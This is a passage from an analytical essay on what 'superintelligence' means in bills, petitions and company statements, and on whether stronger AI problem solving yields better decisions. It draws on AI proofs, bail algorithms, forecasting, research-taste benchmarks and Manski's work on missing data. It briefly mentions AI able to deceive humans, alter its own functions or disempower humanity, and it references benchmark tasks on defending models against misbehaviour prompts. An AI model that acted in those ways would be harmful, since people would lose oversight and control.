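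The disempowerment test classifies systems by how dangerous they are, however narrow their abilities. A system that was brilliant at hacking, persuasion and weapons design but couldn't write a decent poem or diagnose a rash might pass it while failing nearly every research definition. The test also depends on what a system can do, regardless of its goals. A system that only ever designed batteries could pass, just as an army that never attempts a coup is usually capable of one.

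Nobody can safely test whether a system is able to disempower humanity by letting it try. That may be why the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which regulators could look for earlier. Roll Call lists systems' ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. Taken literally, the deception criterion would cover any chatbot that can write a convincing lie. Casar says the bill would not stop all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs, so regulators would presumably need to read it more narrowly.

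### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In October 2025 it launched a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed. The *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to the research definitions and much more demanding than the bill's human-level test.

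The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar than the statement. It defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", whereas the statement requires a clear margin on "essentially all" of them. A system that narrowly outperformed all humans on 501 of a thousand tasks would meet the press release's definition but not the statement's. A system with poor judgement about plans could therefore qualify much more easily under the press release.

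The signatories also use the word differently. In the press release, the actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence a power that people could "by definition" neither understand nor control, but control isn't part of either of the institute's definitions. If Fry were right, the prohibition could never end, because one condition for lifting it is a consensus that superintelligence can be built "safely and controllably". Another actor, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, suggests that when big technology companies talk about superintelligence, they mean AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertising. Someone could oppose all of that without having a view on machines that outperform every scientist.

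Gordon-Levitt and another signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, both want AI tools that help cure diseases. Moore objects only to "autonomous smarter-than-human machines" that nobody knows how to control. Trump's definition of Super Intelligence also covers the medical tools, so a reader who applied that federal definition to the petition's title would think both men wanted to ban tools they had asked for.

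### What the companies mean

Companies have added adjectives to the term "superintelligence". In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta wanted to give everyone "personal superintelligence", an AI that would know its users well and help them reach their own goals. He contrasted this with a plan he attributed to others in the industry, in which a central authority directs superintelligence to automate all valuable work. The word "personal" describes who is supposed to benefit, but not how capable the system must be. An assistant that helped someone plan a holiday slightly better could be personal without being superintelligent in any sense used in research.

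Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, uses "superintelligence" to mean something much more powerful. He finds it "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Giella. Intelligence has no unit that could be multiplied by 1000, but the general meaning is clear. If people couldn't control such a system, giving everybody a personal one would not make it serve them. Zuckerberg's promise must therefore be about a weaker system than Wang describes, or one that somebody has found a way to control.

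Microsoft includes the benefit more directly in the name. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI business, announced work on "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He preferred systems with limits, often built for a particular field such as medicine, to a single system with unlimited autonomy. Such a medical system might be far better than any doctor and still not meet any of the broad research definitions.

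If humanist superintelligence always serves people, as Suleyman defines it, then the claim that it would be good for them is close to true by definition. But the definition doesn't make any actual system safer. The hard question is whether Microsoft has built a system that meets the definition, and answering it still requires evidence that the system would be good for people.

In a 2023 post on governing superintelligence, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI co-founders used the word, without an adjective, for future systems dramatically more capable than AGI. OpenAI's charter had already defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that only just met the Future of Life Institute's press-release definition might therefore count as superintelligence to the people who want to prohibit it, but as AGI to OpenAI.

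### What the claim means under each definition

These differences change what someone is asserting by saying that superintelligence is beneficial:

| Definition | What would qualify today | What "superintelligence is beneficial" asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Spam filters, chatbots and all other AI | AI in general does more good than harm |
| Sanders–Casar, human-level test | Probably the leading models, if "human" means a typical adult | Broadly capable AI, at or above human level, does more good than harm |
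| Sanders–Casar, disempowerment test | Probably nothing, though nobody can test this directly | AI that could overpower humanity would do more good than harm |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Probably nothing | AI far better than everyone at essentially all thinking would do more good than harm |
| The institute's press release | Arguable, depending on who lists the tasks | AI better than everyone at most thinking, perhaps with serious gaps, would do more good than harm |
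| Meta's "personal superintelligence" | Unclear, since the name sets no level of ability | People would be better off with AI that serves their own goals |
| Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" | Perhaps some specialised systems, if they reliably serve people | AI that always serves people would be good for people |
| OpenAI's 2023 usage | Probably nothing | AI far more capable than AGI would do more good than harm |

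The claim in the first row is the easiest to support with evidence, because the systems exist and researchers can measure their effects. But it is little help to anyone deciding whether to build a machine that outperforms all of humanity. The claim about the disempowerment test is coherent, since a system might have dangerous abilities and never use them, but anyone who makes that claim needs a strong reason to expect that the system won't use them.

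People can appear to disagree about superintelligence when they are only using the word for different systems. A hospital manager who follows federal usage might say that superintelligence is beneficial, meaning software that reads scans and schedules operations. A security analyst who has read the Sanders–Casar bill might say that it would be a disaster, meaning a system that could overthrow a government. The analyst would be happy for the hospital to keep its software, and the manager would be horrified by a system that could overthrow the government, so they disagree only about which system to call superintelligence.

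They could find this out by describing the system they have in mind without using the word "superintelligence". The same method works on political slogans. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Under his own order's definition, which covers even spam filters, this means that the country with the best AI wins. Under the disempowerment test, it means that the winner is whoever first builds a machine capable of disempowering humanity, though that machine could presumably disempower the winner too. Sanders's proposed ban would also change under the order's definition, because it would make developers of spam filters liable to 20 years in prison.

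Replacing the word "superintelligence" doesn't remove every disagreement. Trump and Sanders would still disagree about the most advanced AI systems if both called them "large models". Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, while Sanders wants to pause those systems and reach international agreements to ban superintelligence.

A shared word can also make a weak argument look strong. Success at filtering spam or reading scans gives very little reason to trust a machine with a country's energy policy. But because systems that do these tasks count as Super Intelligence in the order's sense, someone might cite their good results as evidence that superintelligence would be good too, even when the word refers to systems that would greatly outperform humans across nearly all cognitive tasks.

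## Solving problems and making decisions

AI systems have recently solved much harder problems than filtering spam. Whether those successes support step 2, that a better problem solver makes better decisions, depends on how much ordinary decisions have in common with those problems.

### Checkable problems and wicked problems

Proving a theorem is about as checkable as a problem can be. The rules of logic determine which steps are allowed, and the goal is the theorem itself. A person or a computer can check a finished proof, so the prover can find a mistake before it does any harm.

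A health authority deciding where to build a hospital has none of these advantages. It must come up with possible sites, and with alternatives to a hospital, such as four clinics and a better ambulance service. Patients, doctors and the finance ministry want different things from the building. Once it opens, nobody can observe how many people would have died if it had been built ten miles further north. Any evidence builds up over decades, after the people who chose the site have retired.

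Many decisions fall somewhere between the two:

| | Proving a theorem | Ordering stock for a shop | Siting a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | The rules of logic fix them | A quantity of each product | Open-ended |
| Goal | Given | Mostly given, as profit | In dispute |
| Verifying success | Conclusive | Approximate, from sales and waste | Requires a guess about what another site would have done |
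| Feedback | As soon as someone checks | Every week | Over decades, and only once |

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called problems like the hospital's "wicked", meaning that they resist the methods that work on "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding the structure of a chemical compound. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. The authority might think that patients live too far from a hospital, that existing hospitals have too few nurses, or that damp housing is making people ill. Each diagnosis points to a different remedy, so how the authority states the problem partly determines the solution.

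Rittel and Webber listed nine other features, several of which matter for AI. Answers to wicked problems are good or bad, not true or false. Planners have no rule for when to stop looking for a better answer, and they usually stop because they run out of time or money. Every attempt counts, because a city can't build a hospital as a trial and then undo all its effects. Rittel and Webber also wrote that a planner has "no right to be wrong". Nobody blames scientists for proposing a hypothesis that later fails, but planners are responsible for what their decisions do to people.

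Wicked problems usually contain tame ones, though. If the authority has 30 possible sites and money for three hospitals, it can choose among 4,060 combinations, and a computer can quickly find the one with the shortest average journey. With 100 sites and ten hospitals, there are about 17 trillion combinations, and a better problem solver would help. Suppose it finds one plan with an average journey of 14 minutes, but 50 minutes for people in the remotest village, and another with an average of 17 minutes and a longest journey of 30. To choose between them, the authority still has to decide whether a shorter journey for the village is worth adding three minutes to the average.

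### What AI has solved, and how people checked it

In November 2026 people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Mathematicians had been unable to prove it since 1859. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted the news before covering it in detail, and described a Lean proof obtained through Anthropic's model Claude. Lean is a language for writing proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. People still have to confirm that the statement at the top of a Lean file is the theorem they care about, but this is much less work than reading the whole proof.

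A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, more than a billion for 30 variables. Some algorithms are faster than trying them all, but the hypothesis held that the time even the fastest algorithm needs must grow exponentially with n. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that the refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

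People did more of the checking in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), by the computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which the two then simplified and strengthened. One of the problems, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Standard methods take roughly n² steps for a list of n numbers, and many researchers had assumed no method could do substantially better. The new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting any extra work the method needs. The result matters because it overturns an assumption, but it has almost no practical use for solving 3SUM. A proof checker can confirm that the exponent is right, but not whether finding it was a good use of a powerful computer.

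These results are very strong evidence for step 1 where problems are checkable. They are also evidence for step 2, because anyone looking for a proof has to decide which ideas to pursue and when to give up. But a search for a proof can succeed even if most of those decisions are bad. Suppose a system finds a proof in only 1% of its attempts. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, and the checker will pick out the one that worked. A health authority deciding where to build a hospital gets only one attempt, so an adviser who was right 1% of the time would almost certainly lead it to choose the wrong place.

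Games are harder for a sceptic to dismiss, because a player can't take moves back. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose mechanics the player has to work out while playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions on 96% of the levels than the median person tested. It turned what it saw into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. Its score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the surrounding software let it reuse its earlier reasoning. Working out an unfamiliar situation with few wasted moves is part of what people mean by good judgement. But games, unlike many real decisions, respond to every action immediately and have an undisputed definition of winning.

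### Human judgement as a low bar

The best argument for step 2 is that people are bad at wicked problems, so a machine could improve on their judgement without being wise or good at such problems itself. Human judgement is biased, and it is also noisy, which means that different people given the same facts, or the same person on different days, reach different conclusions.

The evidence for this argument is older than modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared the predictions of professionals, such as doctors and psychologists, with those of formulas, which were often very simple. The formula was substantially more accurate in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65, and substantially less accurate in eight. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The professionals did worse relative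 to the formulas when they had information from an interview, which suggests that meeting someone can make a judge more confident but not more accurate.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied decisions with more at stake in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The law there required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. They trained an algorithm on hundreds of thousands of past cases to predict that risk. They estimated that judges following the algorithm's risk ranking could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in failures to appear.

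The estimate was difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. Strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the researchers started with the people lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record. They had the algorithm choose the riskiest of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a strict judge would, then compared the results with those of strict judges. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how judges would react to an algorithm in a courtroom.

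Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it ranked defendants by risk better than the judges did, even though it had no information they lacked. It probably did better because it applied their usual policy every time, while the judges sometimes departed from it for reasons unrelated to risk. This is very direct evidence that noise makes decisions worse.

But a bail decision has two main options and, at least in New York, a goal set by law. The outcome is usually known within months, and an algorithm can learn from hundreds of thousands of earlier cases. Bail is therefore more like ordering stock than siting a hospital. Judges may also care about things the algorithm ignores, such as whether a defendant would lose a job. Kleinberg and colleagues tried several other definitions of the goal, including ones that gave weight to violent crime and to racial disparities,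 and the algorithm still outperformed the judges, but they could test only goals that could be measured with recorded data.

### People working with AI

People working with AI do worse on average than whichever of the two is better alone, even though they might be expected to beat both if people and machines make different mistakes. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that this gap was 0.23 standard deviations, although the combination did better than people alone. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people made decisions. The combination tended to do better in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image.

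The result depended on whether the people or the AI did better on their own. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people advised by the AI 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. People who know the subject seem to be better at telling when the AI is wrong. This complicates step 2, because the more a system outperforms its users, the less likely they are to know when to overrule it.

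Medical trials are more encouraging, although most of the published ones tested models that are now far behind. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors five written cases. The cases had no single right answer because they were about management, such as which treatment to start and how to raise a difficult subject with a patient. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who used only conventional sources, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 by itself scored about as well as the doctors who used it. Other doctors wrote the marking scheme, so the scores measure whether an answer matched what experts recommend, not what would have happened to a patient.

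*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues at OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health, studied 39,849 visits by real patients to clinics in Kenya. Some clinicians had a tool that checked their notes and warned them of possible errors. Doctors who later reviewed the records judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. But patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report that they felt better. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so the study may have been too small to detect a benefit.

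### Forecasting

Forecasts don't need experts to grade them, because they can be checked against what happens. Researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

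In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. After an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101, where lower is better. On a straight-line projection, which had a wide margin of error, the models would match the superforecasters in about November 2026. The models had already overtaken the median member of the public.

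Better forecasts improve decisions only when they change what someone does. Suppose a health service should place a large vaccine order whenever the chance of a severe winter exceeds 60%. It gains nothing from an adviser who improves its estimate from 70% to 75%, because it would place the order anyway, but it gains a great deal from one who corrects 55% to 65%. Organisers of forecasting tournaments also choose questions that will have a clear answer by a fixed date. A minister who wants to know whether a reform will make schools better has to ask about something a tournament could score, such as exam results in three years, which may leave out much of the original question.

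### Choosing experiments

Scientific research combines both kinds of work, since researchers solve checkable problems but also have to choose which problems and experiments to spend time on. They call skill at these choices "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill with eight open-ended tasks from AI research, including selecting data to train a language model and defending a model against prompts designed to make it misbehave.

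Good programmers could do well at such tasks without having good judgement, so Jaffe and Sherburn separated judgement from programming. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret their results. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and reported back. Each run was limited to 40 hours on a single H100, a chip that companies use to train AI. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding assistant and the same limit but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

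The main score, called the multiplier, is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of speed, has doubled only about every 15 months.

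This is the best current evidence for step 2. Choosing an experiment is a real decision, because nobody knows the result beforehand and a bad choice wastes some of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn scored the choices by the experiments' actual results, so expert opinion didn't limit how well the models could score. The baseline was the best of several specialists, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

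However, Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the models can ask for a score repeatedly. To see how much this helped, the researchers made versions of four tasks that withheld the scoring method, so a model had to decide for itself what counted as progress. The multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12, slightly ahead of the best experts, to 0.54, about half as efficient as them. The experts had known the scoring method, so the comparison is unfair to the model, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. But the drop is what we would expect if part of the models' advantage came from having a clear target.

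The models also had weaknesses that a good score could hide. The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found that none contained a component new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so TasteVal has mostly measured skill at combining and adjusting known methods.

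### Choosing what to study

TasteVal gives every model its research question, while *TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, had models choose between questions. It showed them pairs of proposals for AI safety research, which studies how to understand and reduce the risks of AI, and tested whether they could tell which proposal experienced researchers preferred.

An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher had scored one at least two points above the other and was strongly confident after the discussion. Researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time.

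The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in nineteen tests out of twenty, so Fable 5 was barely better than chance, and the other models were no better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), and found two near chance and Astra below it.

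Claude Opus 5 took both tests. It was roughly level with the best human experts at choosing experiments, but its choices of proposals were indistinguishable from chance. Several differences between the tests could explain this. In TasteVal, a model has a fixed question and a numerical score, and learns from each experiment before designing the next. In TASTE, it chooses once between two plans that nobody has carried out, and never learns how they would have gone. Jaffe and Sherburn also compare a model's results with those of experts, while Baig and colleagues compare only opinions.

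The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) defines "number-go-up tasks" as work with a numerical result that anyone can verify. People could safely give such tasks even to AI they don't trust, but they would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. TASTE is about that decision, whereas TasteVal consists almost entirely of number-go-up tasks.

The same split appears in political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Because both results come from one project in one field, differences between benchmarks are less likely to explain the gap. The results suggest that how well the models do depends on whether someone has already set the question.

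Ordinary office work also requires deciding what matters. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, including two at the top of its own index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One reason may be that the models misjudge what people want. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted it to do. OpenAI had said that an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, was better than previous models at "making the right call" when instructions were unclear, and that it waited for the user's input on consequential decisions. Both could be right, since they describe different versions and a newer model isn't guaranteed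 to be better.

### Whether experts are the right judges

A supporter of superintelligence might answer that TASTE measures conformity, because a system that understood AI safety better than the ten researchers would sometimes disagree with them and score lower even when it was right. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the benchmark relies on agreement between people because experts often disagree about such proposals and nobody has an independent record of the right answers.

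The researchers' own record partly supports this objection. Before the discussions, two of them agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. In 17% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed, one researcher had misread the proposal. These specialists were working in their own field, yet their judgments showed the noise that supporters complain about. The 77% figure applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one proposal seemed clearly better, and the human standard for a typical pair is low.

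Even if the standard is low, though, the models may not meet it, and random human error can't explain why they score so badly on the selected pairs. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that each researcher picks it with probability q, and that the researchers make their mistakes independently. Two of them will then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², because they are either both right or both wrong. They agree 77% of the time, so q must be about 0.87. A model that always picked the better proposal would therefore match a researcher's choice about 87% of the time, which is less than 100% because of human error but still more than 77%. Fable 5's score of 60% implies that it picks the better proposal only about 64% of the time.

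The calculation fails if the researchers share the same mistakes, which is possible because all ten came from two organisations with similar interests, and a whole field can be wrong for years. A model that avoided a shared mistake could score below chance and still be right. But the models' errors show little sign of this. Some models changed their estimate of which proposal people would prefer by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order in which the two appeared, a change that no insight into AI safety could justify. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy on the 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points.

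The models may also have had too little opportunity to think. The researchers spent about two and a half hours on every five groups of three proposals, including an hour of discussion, while a model typically wrote a few thousand words or fewer, without any discussion. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more effort. A fairer contest might narrow the gap, although most of the other models didn't improve reliably with more effort.

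The best way to find out who is right would be to carry out the proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si and colleagues did this for research on language models. Expert reviewers in an earlier study had rated ideas from an AI model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours turning one of the ideas into a short paper. When other experts reviewed the papers, ratings fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. So experts can misjudge a proposal before they see its results, which is a reason to distrust the labels in TASTE, although in this case the misjudgement had favoured the AI.

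Doing the same for TASTE would be expensive. Its proposals were modelled on human ones for four-month projects, each with one or two researchers and up to $15,000 of computing a month. At that scale, carrying out all 50 proposals in the benchmark would take between 17 and 33 years of researchers' time and up to $3 million of computing. AI agents might soon do the work for much less, which would make some of these judgements checkable. About 23% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed came from different expectations about, for example, how widely a technique would work, and results could settle many of those. Another 21% came from researchers giving different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of success, and those disagreements could persist after every experiment was finished.

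## Decisions that lack information

Carrying out a research proposal produces facts that nobody could have deduced from the proposal. Many other decisions depend on missing facts, and better reasoning about the available data may not help. Dominitz and Manski base their doubts about superintelligence on this problem in their paper, first released in September 2025 and revised in May 2026.

More data is often the remedy. A poll of 100 randomly chosen voters can easily be off by five percentage points by chance, while a poll of 10,000 will rarely be off by more than one. But if one candidate's supporters are less willing to talk to pollsters, polling more people the same way won't reduce the error this causes. Econometricians call this an identification problem, meaning one that more data of the same kind cannot solve.

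In polling from May 2024 that Dominitz and Manski discuss, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without assumptions about the rest, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters get a precise figure by assuming that people who don't respond have the same preferences as similar people who do.

### Choosing between two treatments

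Nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to someone under an option they did not get. If a patient takes one drug and recovers, no record can show whether the same patient would have recovered on another. Missing poll responses are different, because a pollster could in principle track down some of the people who didn't respond.

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease. Half of the 800 patients who had treatment A recovered, compared with 90% of the 200 who had treatment B. The higher recovery rate doesn't show that B works better, because doctors may have given it mostly to patients who were less ill.

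If everyone had A, the 400 patients who recovered on A would still recover. The 200 who actually had B might all have recovered on A, or none of them might have, so recovery would be between 40% and 60%. If everyone had B, the 180 who recovered on B would still recover, and anywhere from none to all of the 800 who actually had A might too, so recovery would be between 18% and 98%.

Dominitz and Manski give the general formula. If a share p of patients had a treatment and a share r of those recovered, the recovery rate if everyone had that treatment would lie between rp and rp + (1 − p). The width of the range, 1 − p, is the share of patients who did not have that treatment. Records of a million patients in the same proportions would give the same ranges.

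The records fit very different stories about which treatment is better. Here are two of them, with the figures that the hospital can observe in bold:

| | The 800 who had A | The 200 who had B | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1: recovery on A | **50%** | 50% | 50% |
| Story 1: recovery on B | 90% | **90%** | 90% |
| Story 2: recovery on A | **50%** | 95% | 59% |
| Story 2: recovery on B | 40% | **90%** | 50% |

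In story 1, the two groups were equally ill, and B was much better. In story 2, the patients who had B were less ill, and A would have been slightly better for both groups.

A doctor who has to pick one treatment for everybody could compare the worst cases, which are 40% recovery with A and 18% with B, and choose A. The statistician Leonard Savage thought this approach too pessimistic, and in 1951 he proposed minimising the largest possible regret instead. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice available. The largest possible regret from choosing A is 58 percentage points, if A cures 40% and B would have cured 98%. The largest from choosing B is 42 points, if B cures 18% and A would have cured 60%, so a doctor following Savage's rule would choose B.

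Another doctor might use probabilities. If she treats every value in each range as equally likely, the average is 50% for A and 58% for B, which favours B. But nothing in the records supports those probabilities over others, and a doctor who suspected that B would do little for severely ill patients would choose A. Dominitz and Manski regard all three methods as reasonable and none as more intelligent than the others.

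Thinking harder about the records can't reveal which story is true, because both would have produced the same records. A randomised trial could, because doctors can't steer the healthier patients towards B if a coin toss decides who gets which treatment. With 500 patients in each group, the trial would usually measure the difference in recovery to within about six percentage points. But if researchers lose touch with a tenth of the patients in each group, each recovery rate is again uncertain by ten points, before counting chance.

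Before the trial, better reasoning does help in one way, by finding another option. The hospital could give B to a random 58% of future patients and A to the other 42%. If B is better by the full 58 points, the average loss is 0.42 × 58, or about 24 points. If A is better by the full 42 points, the average loss is 0.58 × 42, also about 24. The split cuts the largest possible regret from 42 points to 24, and because the hospital assigns the treatments at random, it also serves as the trial.

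### The price of an assumption

A hospital that can't run a trial can narrow the ranges by making assumptions. According to Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. Assuming that the two groups of patients were alike gives exact answers, 50% for A and 90% for B, but few doctors would believe that assumption. If the hospital makes no assumptions, it avoids making a false one, but the ranges are too wide to show whether A or B is better.

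Dominitz and Manski recommend exploring the assumptions in between. Suppose doctors accept that B's patients were less ill, but are confident that the two groups' recovery rates on the same treatment would differ by no more than 30 points. Then B would cure at least 60% of the patients who had A, and at least 66% of all patients. A would cure at most 80% of the patients who had B, and at most 56% of all patients. B is therefore better wherever the true figures fall within these limits. If the recovery rates could differ by 40 points, the lowest overall figure for B and the highest for A are both 58%, and with any higher limit A could be better.

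The choice of treatment now depends on whether the two groups could have differed by more than 40 points, a question that a specialist in the disease might answer. The calculation shows which piece of outside knowledge would settle the choice, though it adds no data about the patients. A system that had read all the medical literature might well supply that knowledge.

Dominitz and Manski take roughly this view, defining an intelligent decision maker as one who is good at working out which states of the world are realistic. They don't count faster calculation as intelligence, since an abacus also calculates faster than a person. Someone who considers too few states has "incredible certitude", their term for strong belief without a credible foundation, while someone who considers too many throws away useful knowledge. A doctor would make the second mistake by taking seriously the possibility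 that B cures nobody but the 180 patients already on record.

### Why Dominitz and Manski doubt machine learning

Dominitz and Manski see no sign that AI based on current machine learning will do better than people at finding credible assumptions. In the published research they reviewed, machine-learning researchers mostly handle missing data the way statisticians long have. They delete incomplete records, give some records more weight or fill the gaps with invented values, and they usually assume that the missing values resemble the observed ones. Dominitz and Manski found no machine-learning work that used weaker assumptions and accepted a range of values as the answer.

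Most of the notable work that Dominitz and Manski found fills the gaps with invented values, which researchers call imputation or synthetic data. The results then depend heavily on the assumptions used to invent the values, and Dominitz and Manski consider the practice even more problematic because machine-learning researchers pay little attention to the quality of their data. In the hospital example, if half of A's patients recovered, a program might fill in 100 recoveries and 100 failures for the 200 patients who never had A. The hospital would then appear to have a complete set of 1,000 results for A, but the 50% recovery rate among the last 200 would be an assumption. Some methods use one program to invent values and another to try to distinguish them from the observed ones. If the second program fails, the invented values look like the observed ones, but the missing values may still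 be different.

Comparing patients of the same age, weight and blood pressure works if doctors chose treatments using only those facts, but not if they also went by how frail a patient looked. Many researchers expect this assumption to become safer as they record more about each person. Dominitz and Manski argue that nothing guarantees that adding variables will help. They fear that people with huge datasets will conclude that missing data is no longer a problem, and that the usual machine-learning approach "may do more harm than good".

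Dominitz and Manski's evidence supports their warning about common methods better than their forecast about AI, because they reviewed published techniques and did not test any AI system on a problem like the hospital's. A language model can learn their methods from the econometrics literature, and calculating the ranges above takes only simple arithmetic. Judging which assumptions are credible is harder, and current models' near-chance performance at judging research proposals is a reason to doubt that they can do it well. Dominitz and Manski admit that they can't see companies' private research. They also admit that a different form of intelligence might find a way to decide that people can't yet imagine, just as nobody in the nineteenth century could have imagined quantum mechanics. But they firmly believe that the current path won't lead there.

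### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small measurement errors keep growing, so even very good measurements become less useful over time. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos therefore limits some predictions at any level of intelligence. Weather is the usual example. They write that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

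If errors double every day, measuring the atmosphere twice as accurately makes forecasts useful for only one more day, and measuring it ten times as accurately adds a little over three. The gains may be smaller in the real atmosphere, because the smallest errors seem to grow fastest (the butterfly effect). *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites an estimate that starting with a tenth of today's error would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to only about 15 days.

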